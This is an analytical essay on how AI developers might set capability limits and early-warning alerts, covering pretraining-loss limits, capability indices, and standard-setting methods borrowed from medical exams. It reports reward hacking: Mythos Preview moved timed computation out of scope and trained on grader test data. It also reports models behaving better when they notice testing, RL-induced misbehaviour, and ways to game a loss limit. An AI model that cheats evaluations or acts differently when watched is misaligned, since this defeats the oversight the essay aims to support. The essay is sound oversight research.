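OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At the recent rate of decline, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the earlier rate, it would take 17 and 28 months.

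The recent rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems in early 2026, and then quickly trained a few larger models using the research and computing power that had accumulated. If so, the steep fall is a period of catching up. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small.

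The ECI did not accelerate as much, so a company that used a slope ratio as its alert could get different results from loss and the ECI. METR offered a possible explanation in a research note on December 5. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, while many benchmarks let it write at length before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

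### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing his own company's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares Pachocki's aim of avoiding AI self-improvement without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

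机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than training compute, because better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California and New York laws start to treat a model as a frontier model. A limit on loss could restrain these models, which a compute threshold would miss.

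His main objection is that loss cannot register what a model learns from RL. OpenAI's own models show how large the omission can be. The losses below are OpenAI's, and the AECI scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. No rescaling of loss could fix this, because the models rank differently on the two measures.

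Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. This took about eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, a rate of nearly 16 points a year. Anthropic's frontier was improving about that fast before Claude Opus 4.5, according to an earlier version of the index. A limit just below 0.279 would not have slowed the Sonnet models during those months.

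Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around a limit on loss. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or measure its loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Each of these can raise the loss without weakening the finished model, and neither customers nor staff would notice, because they never use the loss directly. But a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results to lower a capability index, and an auditor could more easily catch a lie.

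A developer could raise a model's loss while giving up little capability. For example, it could multiply all of the model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that never occurs. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. That would take GPT-6.2 Astra from 0.761 to 0.866, most of the way back to GPT-4.5, but the model would still rank every real continuation in the same order. Any auditor would spot this trick, but subtler ones might pass as ordinary engineering decisions. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would still be harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged it.

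Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier RL on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how an environment gives rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

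Kaplan supports this with results from four models that went through later training at about the same time. In an automated audit, the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weak. If the scores were unrelated to pretraining, they would still fall in this order about 4% of the time. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

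This evidence also doesn't address Pachocki's worry that stronger pretraining makes misbehavior harder to see. Kaplan accepts that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls. But he replies that monitor models will improve too, and he judges that restricting only pretraining would be riskier overall. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the general capability of finished models (using an index such as the ECI), their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities, which would give evaluators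 time to test it.

The capability index fixes the problem with RL, but its scores still shift between versions of the index, unlike loss on a fixed text. In Kaplan's figures, Claude Fable 5 has an AECI score of 169.9, about 10 points higher than the score Anthropic gave Mythos 5 in September, even though the two models have the same weights.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

On November 30, researchers at the AI safety organization Aether published an estimate of how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Their paper, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov), uses 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

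The researchers measured each model's log-perplexity before its later training, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear equation that predicts the finished model's ECI score:

ECI = *k* + *m* × log-perplexity + *n* × release date.

The coefficient *n*, the yearly gain among models with equal perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

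If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A model 15 ECI points below some dangerous level would reach it in about 2.2 years instead of 1.1. The extra year would help a company that needed time to build safeguards, but the model would still reach the dangerous level without crossing the limit.

Ivanov stresses that it is "far from given" that the result transfers. Leading companies may gain more from later training than open-weight developers do, as Anthropic did with its Sonnet models. Under a limit, companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into everything else, so progress at a fixed perplexity would probably be faster than in the data, and the slowdown smaller. The comparison of speeds also assumes that the ECI has equal intervals.

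### Whether a limit on loss is early and non-arbitrary

Loss is useful as an alert because developers can measure it before RL turns the model into a capable agent, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and it changes smoothly enough to forecast. It works best for dangers that come from a stronger pretrained model, such as reasoning that monitors can't read. It may give no warning of dangers that come from RL, since o1 scored more than 15 AECI points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss.

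A limit can also use up the lead time it seems to create. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that developers would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. When the limit moved, they could apply all of these methods at once, and capability might jump further than in any comparable period without a limit.

A cut score on loss meets the standard of non-arbitrariness within one company, as long as the text, tokenization and format stay fixed, but not between companies. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, but each company uses its own code, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models also use more tokens per word, so a single limit on loss per token would treat them as more advanced than they are. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal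 and that adjusting for this would not be hard.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the companies can compare only the slopes of their curves. Even that comparison depends on whether the declines are measured in absolute or proportional terms. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.26 since GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's by 0.09 since Claude 1, a threefold difference, but the proportional declines are almost equal, at 26% and 28%. Using proportions corrects for a difference in the number of tokens, but not for a difference in how predictable the code is.

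Testing every model on the same text would solve much of this. Ivanov's group measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the three measurements agreed closely, so the choice of text may matter little for broad trends. Agreement between individual datasets was sometimes weaker, so the choice could determine whether a model close to the limit is judged to have crossed it.

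Outside evaluators would probably have to keep the shared text secret. A developer who knew the text could leave similar text out of training to raise the model's measured loss and keep it on the permitted side of the limit. In ordinary testing, the danger is the opposite, that a developer trains on the test and gets an inflated result.

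## Where to place the limit and the alert

A secret shared text would let evaluators compare one company's loss with another's, but someone would still have to decide what loss is too low. Other measures of capability need a cut score too. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to set thresholds in advance because safeguards can take a lot of time and resources to build, but it leaves open how to determine that a model has crossed one. Examination bodies that license doctors have standard procedures for solving a similar problem.

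### How examiners choose a pass mark

The simplest procedure is to set the pass mark at the same percentage every year. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* calls the 60% pass mark of South Korea's medical licensing exam arbitrary. A fixed mark is also more difficult to reach for candidates who get a harder exam, which *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* describes as unfair.

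In the Angoff method, each judge on a panel estimates, for every item, the proportion of barely competent candidates who would answer correctly. If a judge's estimates for four items are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, that judge's cut score is the sum, 2.4 out of 4. The exam's cut score is the average of the judges' cut scores.

Judges find these probabilities very hard to estimate. In an easier version, they decide only whether the borderline candidate would get each item right, but this can give a different cut. If the candidate has a 70% chance on each of ten items, a judge who says yes whenever a right answer is more likely than not sets the cut at 10 instead of 7.

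The bookmark method uses an item response model. The judges receive the items in order of difficulty and mark the hardest one that a borderline candidate would still probably pass. The examiners have to say what "probably" means, and psychometricians call the number they choose the response probability, *R*. The cut score is the ability at which a test taker passes the marked item with that probability. In the Rasch model, this is

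θ = *b* + ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)),

where *b* is the item's difficulty. For the same bookmark, the cut is *b* if *R* is 50%, *b* + 0.69 if it is two-thirds and *b* + 1.39 if it is 80%. Judges who fully understood the question would mark an easier item when *R* is higher, and the cut would stay about the same. Examiners can check this by giving different values of *R* to two panels.

The contrasting groups method relies on judgments about people instead of items. Judges sort candidates whose work they know into competent and not yet competent, and the examiners choose the score that best separates the two groups.

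According to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, most of the literature finds that different standard-setting methods produce different pass marks, though one comparison of Angoff with contrasting groups found no difference. The paper quotes the psychometrician Brennan, who sees little reason to expect the methods to give similar results.

Judges also disagree with one another. If the cut scores of ten judges have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 2.5 points, and a second panel could easily set a cut 5 points away. Judges agree more closely when they see each other's ratings and then rate the items again. But *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion narrowed the spread of estimates without bringing them closer to the candidates' actual results.

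### Borderline candidates that nobody has met

Medical examiners have taught many borderline students, but nobody has experience with an AI model that is only just able to help a novice make a weapon. An Angoff panel could instead imagine the least skilled biologist whose advice would be enough for the novice to succeed, and estimate how that person would do on each ProtocolQA question. The resulting cut score would have a clear meaning for human test-takers, but a model with the same score might still lack something that any such biologist has, such as the ability to recognize an unworkable plan.

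Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the Angoff method on principle. They would base the standard on how important each item's material is to know, rather than on how difficult the item is for borderline candidates. This suits a weapons test, where a few rare practical questions may matter more than a hundred textbook ones. The Ebel method, described in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, uses both importance and difficulty. Judges sort the items by difficulty and relevance, then estimate how a borderline candidate would do on each group.

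The bookmark method could place a limit on a capability index by treating whole benchmarks as items. The limit would then depend heavily on the chosen response probability, which here is the score required on the bookmark benchmark. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on the ECI but different slopes. Raising the required score from 50% to 80% would raise the limit by 6.6 points if a panel chose ARC-AGI as its bookmark, and by 17.3 points if it chose WeirdML. At the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, those increases equal about five months and 13 months of progress.

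The contrasting-groups method would need models known to be dangerous and models known not to be. By the time a developer has the first group, it is too late for a warning. Using human groups instead can fail badly. Biologists with doctorates averaged 14% on some of the "creative biology" questions that Anthropic uses, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the full set. A passing score set between novices and these biologists would have flagged the model, yet Anthropic did not consider the model able to do the biologists' work. Anthropic said it was unclear where to set a passing score and did not treat the test as strong evidence either way.

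### Whether every cut score is arbitrary

A skeptic could say that a panel's number is as arbitrary as 60%, since it depends on who the judges are, which method they use and, in the bookmark method, which response probability they are given. The panel's number may even be worse, because the procedure makes a guess look scientific.

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* supports part of this, describing the setting of a cut score as a complex form of policymaking and not a mathematical technique. But people can give reasons for a policy and check them. Nobody can say why the Korean pass mark should be 60% and not 55%. An Angoff panel, by contrast, records an estimate for every item, so critics can dispute particular estimates, another panel can repeat the exercise, and examiners can compare the estimates with real candidates' results.

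The reply seems right, but it doesn't justify every verdict. If three defensible procedures give cuts of 62%, 66% and 71%, a model that scores 80% has crossed the threshold under all three, and a model that scores 50% hasn't crossed it under any. For a model that scores 68%, the verdict depends on the procedure. The developer could report such a model as undecided and apply the safeguards anyway. This is more honest than choosing one cut, especially after seeing the score.

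### Anthropic's cuts in human hours

Anthropic gave its cut scores meaning by converting them into human working time. For most of its automated research tasks, which have graded scores, it estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. For example, the kernel task requires the model to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with about 1 hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours.

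| Task | Cut score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup | 200× (8 hours), 300× (40 hours) | 190×, or 427× with an experimental setup | 399× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speedup in training a small language model | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 34× | 52× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 21.0 | 30.9 |
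| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Second suite of research tasks | 0.6 (no equivalent in hours) | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour cut. Only three tasks had a 40-hour cut, and it passed two of them. Even so, Anthropic reported the results only for comparison with earlier models and did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automated research.

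The hours make the scores easier to interpret, but they are less precise than they look. On the kernel task, moving from the 8-hour cut to the 40-hour cut requires only a 1.5-fold improvement in speed. Opus 4.6 just missed the 8-hour cut with the standard software and passed the 40-hour cut with an experimental version of that software. A safety team that tested the model only with the standard software would have underestimated it by more than 32 hours. With the standard software, Opus 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had reached 252×.

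For most of the tasks, Anthropic reported the best of 30 attempts. That suits a test meant to rule out a capability, because a model that fails 30 times probably can't do the task. But the best score rises with the number of attempts, so reaching a 40-hour score once doesn't mean a model can reliably replace 40 hours of work.

Mythos Preview also found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before on these tasks. In the task of speeding up training, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded attempts with such problems, and people checked the highest scores. Without these exclusions and checks, the model would have passed a cut score by cheating rather than through research skill.

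The cutoff is least obvious for the second suite, whose score is a weighted average over research tasks. Anthropic calls the line between weak and strong performance subjective. It chose 0.6 as a cautious value below which it could be confident that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so both exceeded the cutoff but would have fallen below one of 0.62.

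Anthropic also had a lower threshold, or "checkpoint", for models that could do a wide range of software tasks taking 2 to 8 hours. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for the harder research threshold, but it solved an average of 21.24 of 45 difficult programming problems, just below the checkpoint's cut of 22.5. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found many faulty items, so flaws in the test may have kept the model below the cut.

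### What a saturated test can still show

A developer can use a test to argue that a model is below a threshold only if the model might fail it. For example, suppose 99% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would pass a test. If a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it takes the test, a failure lowers that chance to 0.3% and a pass raises it to 71%. If safe models improve until 95% of them pass, a pass raises the chance only to 21%.

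Passing a saturated test is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model is above or below the threshold. This left Opus 4.6 in what Anthropic called a "gray zone", at an unclear distance from the threshold. Mythos Preview failed to reach 90% on the compiler task. That would have shown it could not replace Anthropic's researchers only if every model able to replace them would reach that score, and Anthropic did not argue this. By September, when it assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running these tasks.

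For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which worked like a small standard-setting panel. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. Three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that each had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

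An Angoff panel's second round gives every judge a chance to reconsider, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed toward danger, so the count of such answers could fall but not rise. METR adds in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that one respondent never directly said that the chance of replacement was below 50%, and assumes that Anthropic will make this clear. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the raw answers without a follow-up, which is better practice, though it suspected that a discussion would have lowered the numbers again.

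### The price of a miss and of a false alarm

Tests and panels produce a probability that a model is dangerous, and the developer has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability, *M* the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better than waiting if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

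The developer should act once the probability exceeds 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

On an index, this rule sets a safety margin below the limit. Suppose that scores have a standard error of 2 units and that all abilities were equally plausible beforehand. A model that scores 3.3 units below the limit then has a 5% chance of being above it. A developer who asks for "95% confidence" that a model is below the limit is therefore, in effect, treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the margin grows to 4.7 units, and if the two errors are equally bad, no margin is needed.

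The ratio is a value judgment, so more testing can't settle it, but a company can publish it and let others object. They may well object, because the company bears the cost of a delay while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss. The ratio can also differ between the alert and the limit. A false alert means building safeguards sooner than necessary. Wrongly declaring that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level could stop its development, so that decision should require stronger evidence if the alert has already put interim protections in place.

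### An alert six months ahead

An alert has to leave room for progress during the preparations and for error in the score. If an index grows by *g* units a year, preparations take *w* years, the standard error is *s* and the chosen confidence corresponds to *z* standard errors, then

alert = limit − *gw* − *zs*.

The AECI grew by 13.6 units a year before Mythos Preview. Six months of preparation therefore need 6.8 units. With a standard error of 2, one-sided 95% confidence adds 1.645 × 2, or 3.3 units, so the alert belongs about 10 units below the limit. For a limit of 175, it would be at 165. (Anthropic has not set a limit on this index, so the figure of 175 is only for illustration.)

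The margin for error should probably be larger. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The interval extends 3.8 units below the score, as a standard error of 2 would imply, but 7 units above it. The upward error is the one that matters for safety, and 7 units corresponds to a standard error of about 3.6, which moves the alert to 12.7 units below the limit.

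If growth doubles to 27.2 units a year, models cover the 6.8 units in three months instead of six. To keep six months, the developer would have to move the alert from 10.2 to about 17 units below the limit. But confirming that growth has doubled takes time, about four and a half months in the case of Mythos 5. At the doubled rate, models gain 10.2 units in that time, enough to go from the original alert to the limit.

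The calculation also assumes equal intervals. If the scale is stretched at the top, so that the same real improvement counts for twice as many units, models will cover the last 6.8 units in three months even if research continues at a steady pace. The developer would see the same scores as if research had sped up, and would have the same three months to prepare. A straight-line forecast is safest when the limit is close to scores that models have already reached, because the developer then has recent evidence of how long each unit takes.

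Infrequent testing also reduces lead time. If a company scores its models every three months, a model could pass the alert just after one test and gain another 3.4 units before the next. The alert should therefore be 3.4 units lower, which puts it 13.5 units below the limit with the original standard error.

Large jumps between models are harder to allow for. Mythos Preview was 5.8 units above the earlier trend, which had risen by 2.3 units in the two months since Opus 4.6. For a model on the trend line two months earlier, that would be a jump of about 8 units. If a model scored just below an alert set 10 units under the limit, a jump of that size would put its successor about 2 units from the limit, a distance the trend would cover in less than two months. If the first model's score had also been 3.3 units too low, its successor would already be past the limit.

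Allowing for another jump of this size would put the alert about 18 units below the limit. If progress then turned out smooth, the alert would come 16 months early, and the company might start ignoring it. Testing unfinished models during training seems better, because it divides one large jump into several small ones. Anthropic already tests several training snapshots of its models for some dangers, so the extra work would mostly be running enough benchmarks on each snapshot.

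### How many tests an alert needs

An alert can also rely on what an AI model has demonstrated, so that its estimated level of danger is the highest level at which it has passed a test. Bova and colleagues describe this kind of evidence in a theoretical model, where *ŷ* is the highest level that the tests have revealed and *yₜ* is the true level. They assume that an AI model always fails tests above its true level, so *ŷ* is a lower bound on *yₜ*. They call the expected gap between the two the bias of the estimate.

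Their formula shows how many sensitive tests the alert in the example would need. To keep 6.8 of the 10 units for preparation, the tests have to reveal that a model has passed the alert before it gains another 3.3 units. With constant sensitivity *k*, the probability of this is 1 − exp(−3.3*k*), which reaches 95% when *k* is about 0.9 per unit. If *k* is 0.3, the probability of detection is 63% after 3.3 units and does not reach 95% until the model is at the limit.

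Under the same statistical model, the error from saturation grows with time. If the hardest test is at level 50, *ŷ* can never exceed 50. An AI model at 55 then looks at least 5 units less dangerous than it is, and one at 60 at least 10. Adding more tests below level 50 does not reduce this error.

Bova and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between laboratories, which can leave them without enough tests or keep them from acting on the results. Their model has two drawbacks for setting an alert. It puts all dangers on a single scale, and it leaves out false alarms, so it can show how likely a developer is to notice a danger but not whether the developer is overreacting. Mythos Preview's tricks on the research tasks show that models can pass tests above their true level.

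### Five designs with the same six months

Suppose a developer wants at least a 95% chance that the alert has gone off by the time a model is six months from the limit. In a good design, the alert should also rarely go off a year before that.

| Design | Alert for six months' notice | Chance of an alert 18 months ahead | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One all-or-nothing test | One complete success in ten attempts | 76% | The definition of success and the number of attempts |
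| Graded steps | 185 of 200 steps passed | 18% | Independent steps of about equal difficulty |
| Latent ability | 12.7 units below the limit | 2% | The position of the limit and a straight trend |
| Slope rule | No alert if progress is steady | None | The breakpoint and equal intervals |
| Loss limit | 0.711 or 0.778, for a limit of 0.70 | Unknown | The choice of trend and the gains from later training |

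The first two rows use the 20-step task, with the limit at 50% complete success and an error rate per step that halves every year. Six months before the limit, a model passes 95.2% of steps and completes the task 37% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 99% chance of at least one success but only a 93% chance of at least two, so the developer must treat a single success as an alert. Eighteen months before the limit, the model completes the task 13% of the time but has a 76% chance of setting off the alert.

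Scoring the steps separately gives 200 results from the same ten attempts. An alert set at 185 passes goes off 97% of the time at six months and only 18% at 18 months. The graded score's advantage here is that it causes fewer premature alerts. A single bottleneck would remove this advantage.

The cut on latent ability looks best in the table because it combines many tests. With the larger standard error of 3.6, a model 18 months from the limit is 20.4 units below it and has about a 2% chance of scoring above the alert. But this figure depends on knowing the limit. On the ECI, changing the response probability from 50% to 80% moved the limit by 5 to 13 months, which could eliminate the six months of notice or more than triple it. A general index may also miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

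A slope rule can't warn that models are approaching a fixed level of danger. If models improve by a steady 13.6 units a year, the slope ratio stays at 1 even as they pass whatever limit the developer chooses. The rule fits a threshold based on acceleration, such as the one for automated research. For other thresholds, a rising slope is a reason to lower the alert, but waiting to confirm the rise can use up the lead time.

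Loss limits also need an alert, set above the limit. If the limit were 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, an alert giving six months' notice would be at 0.711 on OpenAI's trend before February 2026 and at 0.778 on its trend since then. OpenAI's unreleased November model, at 0.732, has already passed the 0.778 alert but not the 0.711 one. Neither alert would detect gains from reinforcement learning.
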